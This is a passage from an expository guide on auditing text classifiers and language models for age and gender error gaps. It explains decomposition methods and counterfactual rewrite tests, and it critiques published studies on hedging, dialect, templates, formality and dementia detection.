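In an audit, styles take the place of ages and errors the place of deaths. For each style, let *m* and *w* be its shares of men's and women's posts, and let *a* and *b* be the classifier's error rates on men's and women's posts in that style. Then, summing over styles,

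gap = Σ (*m* − *w*) × (*a* + *b*)/2 + Σ (*m* + *w*)/2 × (*a* − *b*).

The first sum is the composition part, which comes from men and women using the styles in different proportions. The second is the within-style part, which comes from differences in error rates between men's and women's posts of the same style. Multiplying out the brackets leaves *ma* − *wb* for each style, so the two parts always add up to the whole gap.

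| Style | Composition part | Within-style part |
|---|---|---|
| Understated | (60% − 40%) × 28% = +5.6 points | 50% × (30% − 26%) = +2.0 points |
| Overt | (40% − 60%) × 11% = −2.2 points | 50% × (12% − 10%) = +1.0 point |
| Total | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

Slightly more than half of the gap is associated with the difference in style. The 5.6 and −2.2 in the composition column are meaningful only as a sum, because the share of overt posts falls whenever the share of understated posts rises. For example, subtracting 20 points from both average error rates would change these figures to 1.6 and 1.8 but leave their total at 3.4.

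A cue can strongly predict errors and still contribute nothing to the composition part of the gap. If the classifier usually fails on sarcastic posts, but men and women are sarcastic equally often, sarcasm does not widen the gap through composition. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same distinction with poverty. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in a country's racial composition may explain little of a change in its poverty rate.

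In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out that Kitagawa's method requires only shares and rates, not individual records. A platform could therefore give an outside auditor the percentages for each style without releasing any posts.

For cues scored on a continuous scale, such as sentiment in VADER, auditors can use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which two economists published separately in 1973 to study wage gaps. It fits one regression line to each group. The composition part, which economists call "explained", is the difference between the groups' average scores multiplied by the slope of one of the lines. The rest, which they call "unexplained", comes from differences between the lines. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method and Kitagawa's decomposition give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, all the cues are categorical, the regressions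 use ordinary least squares, and both use the same weights.

### How the auditor's choices change the split

Kitagawa's formula weights the differences in style by the average of men's and women's error rates. Using women's rates alone gives a composition part of 3.2 points and leaves 3.2 within styles. Using men's rates alone gives 3.6 and 2.8. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a one-sided version, weighted by the original setting's error rates, to compare a model's performance in two settings.

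The choice between men's and women's error rates as weights matters little here because understated posts are harder for the classifier whether a man or a woman wrote them. Suppose instead that its error rates on women's posts were 10% for understated posts and 16% for overt ones. With women's rates as weights, the composition part would be −1.2 points, so the difference in style would seem to narrow the gap. With men's rates, it would still be +3.6 points. Reporting only the average, +1.2, would hide the fact that the two results have opposite signs.

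*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in hospital data. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap when women were the reference group and −0.7 when men were. This is a weak example because neither the −0.7 nor the total gap was distinguishable from zero.

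The researchers also tried 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. Significant reversals seem rare with simple models and more common with complex ones. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting the results for both reference groups, which takes almost no extra work.

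The choice of style categories can matter more than the weights. Suppose the raters divide the understated posts into mild and deadpan ones. In both versions below, women write 20% of each, and the classifier misses 34% of their deadpan posts and 18% of their mild ones. The overall figures for understated posts do not change.

| Style categories | Composition part | Within-style part |
|---|---|---|
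| Understated and overt only | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Men write 45% deadpan and 15% mild, with the same error rates as women | 5.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Men write 15% deadpan and 45% mild, with error rates of 42% and 26% | 1.4 points | 5.0 points |

The original table fits both versions equally well. Finer categories do not always explain more of a gap, and an earlier version of *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) quotes Kitagawa's 1955 warning against expecting them to. An auditor who tries several sets of categories and reports only one can produce almost any split, so it is best to settle on the categories before looking at the errors.

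Scoring mistakes also change the split, even when the writing and the classifier stay the same. If a scorer wrongly marks a quarter of men's overt posts as understated and makes no mistakes on women's posts, the composition part grows from 3.4 to 4.7 points. This assumes that the classifier errs on the mismarked posts as often as on men's other overt posts.

Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 independent posts from each gender, the 95% intervals for the total gap and the within-style part would each extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so the total of 6.4 points would be clearly above zero but the within-style part of 3.0 would not. The auditor can calculate these intervals with the bootstrap, repeating the whole decomposition on each resample of the posts.

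Flexible machine-learning models can replace the linear models in Oaxaca-Blinder, but the figures then calculated for each cue can be misleading. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, constructed a case in which two cues affect the outcome in the same way in both populations, and only the average level of one cue differs. Functional ANOVA, a standard method for dividing a model's output among its inputs, still attributed a difference to how that cue affects the outcome.

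The mistake arises because the method measures each cue's contribution relative to the population's own average. In this example, an opposite change in the model's constant term cancels the mistake, so the unexplained total is correct. But statements about single cues, such as "the classifier reacts more strongly to hedging in women's posts", can be wrong.

### Misreading the adjusted gap

An auditor of a sentiment classifier has to be especially careful when adjusting for sentiment. Suppose the auditor scores the sad posts with the same classifier that is being audited. Because the posts are all sad, every post scored as negative is correct and every other post is an error, whoever wrote it. Men and women then have identical error rates within each score, so the composition part is the full 6.4 points and the within-style part is zero. The result would be the same for any classifier, however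 biased.

Using a different sentiment scorer reduces the problem but does not remove it, because scorers tend to fail on the same posts. A low score may then mean only that a post is hard for software to interpret. Human ratings of how openly a post expresses its feeling are safer, and so are cues that do not measure sentiment, such as length or the number of hedges.

Adjusting for style can also remove what the auditor set out to measure. If men express sentiment less openly, as Thelwall suggested, and the classifier therefore misses more of their sadness, style is a mediator, and the composition part of the gap belongs to the effect of gender on errors. A mental-health service that relied on the invented classifier would overlook 22.8% of men's sad posts and 16.4% of women's, and the harm to the men it overlooked would be the same whatever the reason. Reporting only the 3.0 points that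 remain within styles would understate the harm by more than half. That figure is useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether the classifier does equally well on posts that express sadness in similar ways.

Labour economists face the same difficulty when they study the wage gap between men and women. Gender can affect the jobs people take and the experience they gain, and conventional decompositions of the gap control for both. Huber (2014) showed that these decompositions implicitly assume a model of mediation that is probably too simple, so the explained and unexplained parts of the gap may have no causal interpretation.

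The gap that remains after adjustment does not by itself measure discrimination. Oaxaca notes in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women* that using the remaining wage gap this way requires agreement on which qualifications are relevant. An auditor similarly has to decide which differences in style, if any, make it acceptable for a classifier to do worse on one group's posts.

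The remainder also includes the effects of everything the auditor did not measure. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide a classifier's performance gap in much the same way and list several possible sources of the remainder. The relationship between the measured variables and the outcome may really differ between groups, but the groups' data may also contain different amounts of measurement error, the outcome may be defined differently in each group, or the analysis may lack an important variable. With sad posts, for example, men and women may use the "sad" tag for different feelings, or men's understated posts may contain more irony.

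The classifier can still be at fault when differences in sentiment, tone and word choice account for much of the gap. If its developers trained it mostly on posts that name the feeling, its poor results on understated posts come from that choice, and better training data might improve them.

### Ageing and dementia

Adjustment is harder still when a classifier is meant to detect a condition that affects language much as age does. People with dementia pause more and have more trouble recalling stories, and normal ageing can also increase pauses and weaken short-term memory. In *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia*, Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz (2018) trained classifiers to detect dementia from 413 features of recorded speech and its transcripts, and tried to stop them from relying on age. The researchers wanted to remove the signs of age and keep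 the other differences in language, which is the reverse of the auditor's usual problem.

The study used two datasets. DementiaBank has about 400 descriptions of a picture, given by people of known age between 45 and 90. Famous People has 245 transcripts of interviews, debates and other public appearances by 17 well-known people, including Ronald Reagan. In both datasets, the older speakers more often had dementia.

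One method they tried, residualisation, predicts each feature from the speaker's age and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If healthy people pause more as they get older, a 75-year-old's pauses count only by how much they exceed what is normal at 75. The researchers estimated the age trend from healthy speakers alone. If they had included speakers with dementia, the trend would have absorbed some of the effect of dementia, and subtracting it would have removed some of the information the classifier uses to detect the condition.

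Another method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to speakers whose age is unusual for the way they speak, so that age and language are ideally unrelated in the weighted data. Zhu and colleagues compared both methods with their own neural networks. In these, one network compresses the features into a short summary, and a second is trained to predict the speaker's age from it. The first is trained to produce summaries that help detect dementia but make age hard to predict.

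The researchers measured the result by splitting the speakers into two age groups and adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates.

| Method | DementiaBank: accuracy | DementiaBank: sum of gaps | Famous People: accuracy | Famous People: sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 77% | 17 points | 65% | 37 points |
| Linear residualisation | 74% | 21 points | 69% | 27 points |
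| Quadratic residualisation | 74% | 16 points | 66% | 32 points |
| Inverse probability weighting | 70% | 11 points | 63% | 32 points |
| Simplest of the new networks | 75% | 8 points | 64% | 22 points |

Neither of the older methods worked reliably. On DementiaBank, linear residualisation lowered accuracy and widened the gaps, while weighting narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy by seven points. On Famous People, linear residualisation worked better than weighting and even raised accuracy. Residualisation also requires the age of every new speaker, which a service that analyses anonymous recordings would not have.

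The new network did better on both datasets, but the figures are very uncertain. The unadjusted classifier's figure of 17 points has a spread of 14 points either way. The significance tests for Famous People have 38 degrees of freedom, more than twice the number of speakers, so they must count repeated results from the same people as separate evidence.

It is also unclear how much the classifiers relied on age. Zhu and colleagues argue that neural networks can infer age from these features, and report that a simple network's estimates for DementiaBank were off by 15.5 years on average. But the standard deviation of the speakers' ages was only nine years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by at most nine years on average. The network also did worse than this kind of guess on Famous People, where its average error was 14.3 years and the standard deviation was 13.6.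 The difference in error rates between younger and older speakers is therefore better evidence of a problem than the age estimates. However, that difference could also arise if dementia affects speech differently at different ages.

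## Rewriting texts to change one style feature

Texts by different people may still differ in ways the auditor did not measure, even after careful adjustment for style. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives hedged hotel reviews lower scores than plain ones. The hedged reviews might also be longer, have more typos or describe worse hotels, and any of these could explain the lower scores. In a rewrite test, the auditor takes one review, removes the hedges and runs the classifier on both versions. Both versions have the same author and describe the same hotel, so neither factor can explain a change in the score.

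To measure the effect of removing hedges, an auditor subtracts the classifier's score for the hedged version of each text from its score for the plain version, then averages the differences over many texts. It is hard to produce a second version that differs only in hedging. Auditors swap words from a list, fill in sentence templates or have a language model rewrite the text, and each method can change more than the auditor intended.

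### Swapping words

In a word swap, a program deletes or replaces every word on a list. The rest of the text stays the same, and anyone can inspect the list. But the program ignores context. Deleting "I think" from "I think about that view every day" leaves a fragment, and deleting "maybe" from "maybe the heating was broken" turns a guess into a complaint. Most hedges also have no neutral equivalent. Replacing "maybe" with "certainly", for example, removes doubt but also adds confidence.

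Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, measured how often such edits succeed. They removed mentions of minority groups from online comments, which is not a change of style, but an auditor of style can use the same checks. Raters judged whether each new version read fluently, whether the mention had gone, whether the comment still deserved the same label (toxic or harmless), and how close its meaning was to the original on a scale from 0 to 4. A version was usable if it passed the first three checks and scored at least 2 for meaning. These are the results for comments that mentioned Islam:

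| Method | Fluent | Mention gone | Same label | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Replacing listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice, a small model that generates variations | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Rewriting by a large language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

Replacement probably did best here because one religion can easily stand in for another. For comments about transgender people, only 35% of the replacements were usable, about the same as for the language model (36%), though the 35% comes from just 20 comments.

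The choice of method also affected the test results. Among the usable versions, the average score from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, fell by 0.08 after replacement, 0.15 after rewriting by the language model and 0.17 after deletion. Different comments passed the checks under each method, which may explain some of the variation. In the examples that Fryer and colleagues print, deletion and replacement also put the whole comment in lower case, so even replacing a word can introduce an unplanned difference.

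### Swear words and grammar in African American English

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) used word swaps in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* to investigate why hate-speech classifiers so often flag tweets in African American English. The study concerns dialect and race, not age or gender, but men's more frequent swearing could lead to a similar gap between men and women.

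The researchers trained two classifiers on different collections of labelled tweets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had rated at least 90% likely to be in African American English. They then replaced swear words in tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass", which produced about 6,000 pairs of original and edited tweets.

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
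|---|---|---|
| First classifier, "offensive" | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| First classifier, "hate" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Second classifier, "abusive" | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Second classifier, "hate" | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The drop in "offensive" labels is weak evidence of bias. The definition behind those labels counts any tweet with profanity as offensive, so a perfect classifier would also change its label when the profanity is removed. The drop in "hate" labels from the second classifier is more worrying. Many of the swapped words were slurs that African American speakers often use without hostility, and Harris and colleagues argue that few of the tweets were hate speech. But they had no reference labels for these tweets, so the table reports how often the classifiers flagged them and can't show how often they were wrong.

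The researchers inspected 50 of the reworded tweets and found that 78% no longer contained swear words and kept their meaning. Because the sample was small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Failed rewordings may partly explain why the first classifier still labeled 64% of the reworded tweets offensive, compared with 28% of the full collection.

To test grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for listed words and phrases, such as "finna" (about to), "they be" and "don't never", instead of rewriting the tweets. They sorted the matches into four grammatical categories. The first classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, close to its rate for the whole collection. They conclude that these four kinds of grammar have little effect.

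That conclusion rests on weaker evidence than the one about swear words. Tweets without a match were still very likely to be in African American English, so the comparison doesn't show how the classifier would treat the same tweet in standard grammar. The list also includes "wanna", which is common in casual English generally and was a sign of younger speakers in Jansen and colleagues' British conversations. A rewrite test would change "They walking too fast" to "They are walking too fast" and compare the outputs. Harris and colleagues recommend this kind of direct comparison for future work.

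### Filling in templates

A template is a sentence with a blank, such as "This was ___ the best room we've had", which the auditor can leave empty or fill with "maybe" or "probably". The rest of the sentence stays fixed, and a few templates can produce thousands of pairs whose meaning is easy to check. But templates are less realistic than most reviews or posts because they tend to be short and express a single idea. The auditor's wording of the rest of the sentence can also influence the result as much as the word in the blank.

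In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded seven templates that other researchers had used to look for gender bias in sentiment classifiers. The templates vary the gender of the person mentioned, not the author's. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotional state]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotional state] due to the situation". For each template, they tested whether the classifier's scores for male and female versions differed significantly.

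Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion about bias than the original. This probably overstates the instability, because 12 of the 13 only changed whether the difference was statistically significant, which can happen when the size of the difference barely changes. The other reversed the direction of the bias.

A toxicity classifier showed larger changes. After rewording, a measure of how much false negative rates varied across identity groups rose from 1.22 to 2.77, while the same measure for false positives fell from 7.69 to 5.78. An auditor who tried only the original templates would have badly underestimated how much missed toxicity differed between groups. Using many templates and reporting the spread of results guards against this. The auditor can also make the same change in a sample of real sentences to see whether the classifier responds similarly.

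### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can follow an instruction such as "remove the expressions of doubt and change nothing else". It can distinguish the hedge "I think" from a literal use of the words and restructure a sentence that would otherwise be ungrammatical. The result usually reads naturally, but the auditor has little control over what else changes.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, used this method to test how language models judge job applicants. They collected 100 common interview questions, had GPT-4o produce hedged versions of good answers, and checked by hand that both versions of each answer gave the same information. Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale, and all seven gave the hedged answers lower scores. The average score was about 20% lower for hedged answers (2.61) than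 for confident ones (3.28), although the paper's abstract gives 25.6%.

It is harder to tell whether the content stayed the same. The models' explanations of their hiring decisions cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take these similar figures as a sign that the answers were equally detailed. But an employer who hears "I think the cache caused the crash" also learns that the candidate isn't sure.

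Checks on a language model's rewrites therefore have to cover several things:

- **Meaning.** Raters read both versions without knowing which is the original and note any fact or opinion that appears in only one. They also decide whether the reference label still applies.
- **Realism.** Raters see rewrites mixed with real texts from the same platform and try to pick out the rewrites.
- **Success of the change.** Raters or a style scorer confirm that the hedging has changed. The auditor also measures features that should have stayed the same, such as length, spelling and sentiment.

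Discarding the pairs that fail can bias the sample. If the rewriting model often gets slang wrong, most of the discarded posts may be by teenagers, and the test will mainly measure how the classifier treats older people's writing. Reporting the failure rate for each author group would reveal this.

### Rewriting artefacts and double rewriting

Even a rewrite that passes these checks can contain artefacts, meaning unrequested changes that affect the classifier's output. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change. They were studying reward models, which developers use in training to score the quality of a language model's answers. Like many classifiers, a reward model takes in a text and returns a number, so the same problem and remedy apply to both.

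The remedy is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a hedged review full of typos a score of 0.40. A language model removes the hedges, and the score rises to 0.52. The auditor then asks the model to put hedges back into its rewrite, and this version scores 0.47.

| Version | Hedged? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| First rewrite | no | no | 0.52 |
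| Second rewrite | yes | no | 0.47 |

The first rewrite, which removes the hedges, scores 0.12 higher than the original but only 0.05 higher than the second rewrite, which keeps them. Both rewrites have the model's spelling and polish, so the auditor should attribute only 0.05 to removing the hedges. The remaining 0.07 is the difference between the original and the second rewrite, which are both hedged, so it should be attributed to the model's other changes.

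For reviews that start out plain, the auditor works in the opposite direction. Write *S* for the classifier's score and *R*(*x*, style) for the model's rewrite of text *x* in a given style. The estimated effect of plain over hedged wording is then

*S*(*R*(*x*, plain)) − *S*(*R*(*R*(*x*, plain), hedged)) if *x* is hedged, and

*S*(*R*(*R*(*x*, hedged), plain)) − *S*(*R*(*x*, hedged)) if *x* is plain.

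The auditor averages these differences over many texts because the model's unrequested changes vary and cancel out only on average. Separate averages for hedged and plain originals are also useful, because removing hedges from cautious writers' reviews may have a different effect from adding them to blunt writers' reviews.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail if the model added emphatic words only when it removed hedges. The second is that these changes shift the score by the same amount whatever the text's style. This would fail if a classifier penalised typos only in confident prose.

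The researchers also tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change whether each review began with one. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One review with typos scored −7.6, and both its first and second rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across all the reviews, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

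Another test measured how much length affected an actual sentiment classifier. The effect should be small. The researchers selected reviews so that the longer ones were more often positive, and comparing long and short reviews directly then showed a large false effect. Single rewrites came close to the right answer but became less accurate as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger, while double rewriting gave stable results. The second rewrite made less difference here than in the test with typos.

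Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews, so cost is hardly an obstacle. A more serious limitation is that the final comparison uses two texts written in the language model's prose. Double rewriting can therefore miss a classifier's reaction to "maybe" if it occurs in a teenager's unpunctuated post but not in a tidy paragraph. The method also can't correct for changes in meaning. If the model weakens an opinion every time it adds a hedge, the estimated effect of hedging still includes the effect of the weaker opinion.

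### Changing formality and measuring bias scores

In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined whether style affects tests for bias in language models. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other does not. One pair consists of "The man was highly skilled in CAD engineering" and the same sentence about a woman. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% indicates no overall preference.

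The researchers rewrote both sentences of each pair in a more formal or more informal style. For example, they changed "highly skilled" to "really good". On average, three annotators judged that 92.5% of the formal rewrites and 95.3% of the informal ones kept the original meaning. They rewrote any sentence they did not all accept. The researchers then calculated new bias scores for eight language models.

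| Bias score | Change after informal rewriting | Change after formal rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| All nine kinds of bias | fell in all eight models, by 4.1 to 8.3 points | fell in all eight, by 1.7 to 7.8 points |
| Gender | fell in all eight, by 3.0 to 9.4 points | fell in seven, by 0.6 to 7.8 points; rose in one, by 0.7 |
| Age | fell in all eight, by 0.2 to 17.0 points | fell in four, by 1.3 to 19.2 points; rose in four, by 0.2 to 7.4 |

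Zhao and colleagues conclude that informal style substantially reduces the scores. But formal rewriting also reduced the overall score in every model. Opposite changes of style should not have the same effect, so part of the reduction probably comes from the rewriting itself. Comparing the informal rewrites with the formal ones should remove much of this artefact, since the same procedure produced both. The difference between them is about five points for one of the Llama models, whose score had fallen by 8.3 points, and almost nothing for the two largest OPT models. The age results are especially uncertain because CrowS-Pairs has only 87 pairs about age, so each one moves the score by more than a point.

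The researchers also left the sentences intact and put "It's important to acknowledge that:" or a similar phrase in front of them. This changed the overall score by less than two points. But on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs more accurately when the link fits a gender stereotype, the same phrase raised one OPT model's accuracy gap from 11 to 24 points.

This study covers the age and gender of the people mentioned in the sentences, not of the writers. It measures a language model's preferences, not a classifier's errors on different authors' writing. For auditors comparing groups of authors, it mainly shows that results can depend on the style of the test texts. The same classifier may show a larger or smaller gap between groups on chat messages than on formal essays.

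### Content and style in school essays

Rewriting can also help explain a gap between groups. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) covers 20,759 persuasive essays by American school students, which trained raters scored from 1 to 6. Students from better-off families averaged 3.65 and students eligible for federal assistance averaged 2.98, a gap of 0.67 points. The researchers wanted to know how much of the gap came from what the students argued and how much from how they wrote.

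The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every essay at six levels of writing quality while keeping its arguments. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers discarded those it flagged as changing the content, which were between 0.2% and 4% of the rewrites at each level. They trained a separate model on the raters' scores for each group of students and used these models, instead of human raters, to predict the rewrites' scores.

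Since every essay existed in the same six styles, the researchers treated the remaining gap between the groups' average rewrite scores as a difference in content. They treated the part of the original gap that the rewriting removed as a difference in style. A third part came from the two scoring models scoring the same essays differently.

| Part of the gap | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.456 | 69% |
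| Style | 0.173 | 26% |
| Scoring models | 0.034 | 5% |

This calculation assumes that content and style add separately to the score, that the rewrites preserve content, and that each level of rewriting shifts both groups' scores equally. The researchers checked the last assumption by comparing how much each group's predicted scores rose between levels. The rises were nearly the same for both groups and ranged from several tenths of a point to well over a point.

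It is less clear that the rewrites preserved only content, or that they left the content unchanged. Better-off students wrote 83 more words on average, and a rewrite that keeps all of a long essay's points will usually stay long, so much of any advantage from length counts as content. GPT-4o could also add ideas. In one printed example, a student mentions the view that teacher-designed projects would help students learn over the summer. The highest-level rewrite says they would offer "a structured opportunity for summer learning", although the student had not mentioned structure.

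The split also depends on the instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite the essays but didn't name a level, the share for content rose to 76% and that for style fell to 19%. They describe the split as a way of dividing up the observed gap, not as proof of what caused it.

The study is about family background, and gender and school grade appear only as subgroups. Style accounted for 26% of the gap between richer and poorer boys and 27% of the gap between richer and poorer girls. It accounted for 27% of the gap between richer and poorer students in grade 8 and 42% in grade 11. None of these figures compares boys with girls or younger with older students.

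An auditor could still use the design to study an error gap by age or gender, rewriting both groups' texts in a common style and measuring the gap again. But rewriting a whole text to change its style can also remove signs of the author's identity. If the gap shrank, the auditor would not know which change had reduced it.

### From the effect of a style to its share of the gap

A rewrite test estimates how much a change of style alters the classifier's output. To estimate how much that style contributes to a gap between groups, the auditor also needs to know how often each group writes that way. Suppose hedging lowers a review's score by 0.05, and 40% of women's reviews and 30% of men's contain hedges. If the effect is the same for everyone, hedging lowers women's average score relative to men's by 0.05 × (40% − 30%) = 0.005. This resembles the composition part of a decomposition, except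 that the auditor estimates the effect by rewriting the same texts rather than comparing different ones.

A style feature can have a large effect on scores and still explain very little of the gap between women and men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Suppose the hedged answers in their experiment contained 40 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones, and each hedge lowered the score by the same amount. The 0.67-point penalty for a heavily hedged answer would then produce a gap of about 0.03 points between the average woman and the average man. A candidate of either gender who hedged as much as the experiment's hedged answers would still lose the full 0.67 points.

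When studying an error gap, the auditor has to count errors as well as changes in score. If a classifier calls a review positive when its score is at least 0.50, a rise from 0.47 to 0.52 changes the label, but a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 does not. The same shift in scores could cause many errors in a group whose texts often score close to the threshold and few in a group whose texts rarely do.

The effect may also differ between men's and women's texts, so it is worth calculating separately for each. If hedging lowered women's scores by 0.08 and men's by 0.02, the average would still be about 0.05. But even if men and women hedged equally often, in 35% of their reviews, women's average score would fall by 0.021 more than men's. The effect might differ because the classifier combines the hedge with other signs of the author's gender, or because women use hedges in different kinds of sentence.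 To distinguish these explanations, an auditor has to vary the signs of gender, as Van Koevering and Field did by rewriting texts with features associated with women or men.

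## Changing the signs of age or gender, and checking what they measure

To test whether a classifier reacts to signs of age or gender, an auditor changes those signs and leaves the rest of the text alone. When a text states the writer's age or gender, this can be as simple as swapping one word. Implicit cues are harder to change without changing something else. For example, adding hedges and tag questions makes a text look more like a woman's but also more tentative, so the auditor has to work out which change the classifier reacted to.

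### Swapping "old" for "young"

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 sentiment tools on sentences from a blogging community of older adults. They chose 121 sentences that called people or their age "old", such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and made a second version of each by replacing "old" with "young". Each tool rated both versions as negative, neutral or positive.

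The researchers report that the tools were 66% more likely to rate a sentence positive if it contained "young". The 66% is the increase in the ratio of positive to neutral ratings. The other estimates in the same regression imply that the share of positive ratings rose from about 31% to 44%, an increase of roughly 40%.

The 1.66 estimate applies only to tools that look words up in a list and whose developers validated them on something other than social media. For tools that learn from labelled texts, the regression multiplies this figure by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or almost no effect. An average over many tools is also a poor guide to any one of them. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one at a time, only four of the 15 rated the "young" sentences positive significantly more often.

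A changed rating isn't necessarily an error, either. The sentences had no reference labels, and the swap can alter what a sentence means. "Young age is worth waiting for" makes little sense, so its correct rating is unclear.

The main limitation for an audit of author groups is that the swap changes the age of the person described but not the writer's age or style. "This young guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" still comes from a blog for older people. A tool could give both versions the same rating and still make more errors on older people's writing. A tool that rates "old" as negative might also produce an error gap between age groups, but only if one group uses the word more often than the other.

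To find the source of the association, Díaz and colleagues also trained their own sentiment classifier on more than a million tweets. Its confidence that a sentence was positive averaged 0.59 for "young" sentences and 0.52 for "old" ones. When they removed the 13,781 tweets that contained either word and retrained the classifier, the difference fell from 0.067 to 0.006. They concluded that the bias came from the labels of the removed tweets.

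This result is less surprising given that the classifier treats a text as an unordered set of words and cannot use a word that never appeared in its training data. Once the tweets were removed from that data, swapping "old" for "young" could hardly affect its output. The classifier may still have treated other signs of age, such as "retired", as negative. The researchers acknowledge that their method addresses only explicit mentions of age.

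### Adjectives associated with youth or age

In another experiment, Díaz and colleagues tried to vary age without mentioning it. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Starting with the numbers for "stubborn", subtracting those for "young" and adding those for "old" gave "obstinate", while swapping "young" and "old" gave "courageous". The same procedure turned "unique" into "distinctive" (older) and "innovative" (younger).

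The researchers did this for 500 common adjectives, using ten sets of embeddings, and put the resulting words into sentences such as "The ___ man went to the movies". For comparison, they used the word closest in meaning to each original adjective. Relative to neutral ratings, the tools gave positive ratings 0.91 times as often for the "older" adjectives as for the comparison words, and 1.09 times as often for the "younger" ones.

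These adjectives differ in sentiment as well as age. A sentiment tool should score "courageous" higher than "obstinate", whoever they describe, because one is praise and the other is criticism. "Innovative" and "distinctive" are closer in sentiment, but "innovative" is still the clearer compliment. The experiment is good evidence that the embeddings place more flattering words near "young", but weak evidence of age bias in the sentiment tools, which may have scored those words higher only because they are more flattering.

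A better test would use words that differ in their association with age but express equal praise. This would test how authors write rather than whom they write about. One possible pair comes from Jansen and colleagues' British conversations, where "cool" pointed to speakers under thirty and "wonderful" to speakers over fifty. If human raters judged "a cool film" and "a wonderful film" to be equally positive, a consistent difference in a tool's scores would be harder to attribute to sentiment.

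### Requests in a "women's" or "men's" style

Van Koevering and Field changed the implicit cues in people's own writing. They took 427 real requests to chatbots: 200 for help with e-mails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. The women's-style version had more hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The men's-style version was more direct, with "I" in place of "we" and plainer adjectives.

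One user had asked for a cover letter for a tourist visa. The women's-style version began "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", and the men's-style version began "Write a cover letter". The researchers sent both versions of every request to four language models and compared the replies.

The outcome here is generated text rather than a classifier's label. A cover letter has no reference label, so the study can't measure an error gap. The researchers measured the replies' length, average word length, readability, formality and politeness.

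Women's-style requests tended to produce replies that were easier to read, with shorter words. GPT-4's replies to them were also less formal. On Heylighen and Dewaele's formality formula, its e-mails averaged 60.2 for women's-style requests and 63.1 for men's-style ones, and its job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7. The evidence for resignation letters is unclear because the paper's text gives a *p*-value of 0.033 for the difference in formality, but a table in the appendix gives 0.239.

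The replies were about equally polite, even though the women's-style requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers. The models therefore did not copy every feature of a request.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies and judge which author seemed more competent. It chose the reply to the men's-style request 25 times and the reply to the women's-style request 11 times, and rated 67 pairs a tie. They treat this as a preliminary check because it covers only one model's replies, including fewer than half of the job applications and none of the e-mails. Still, it suggests that most of the differences were too small to change the impression a letter makes.

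### How realistic the rewrites were

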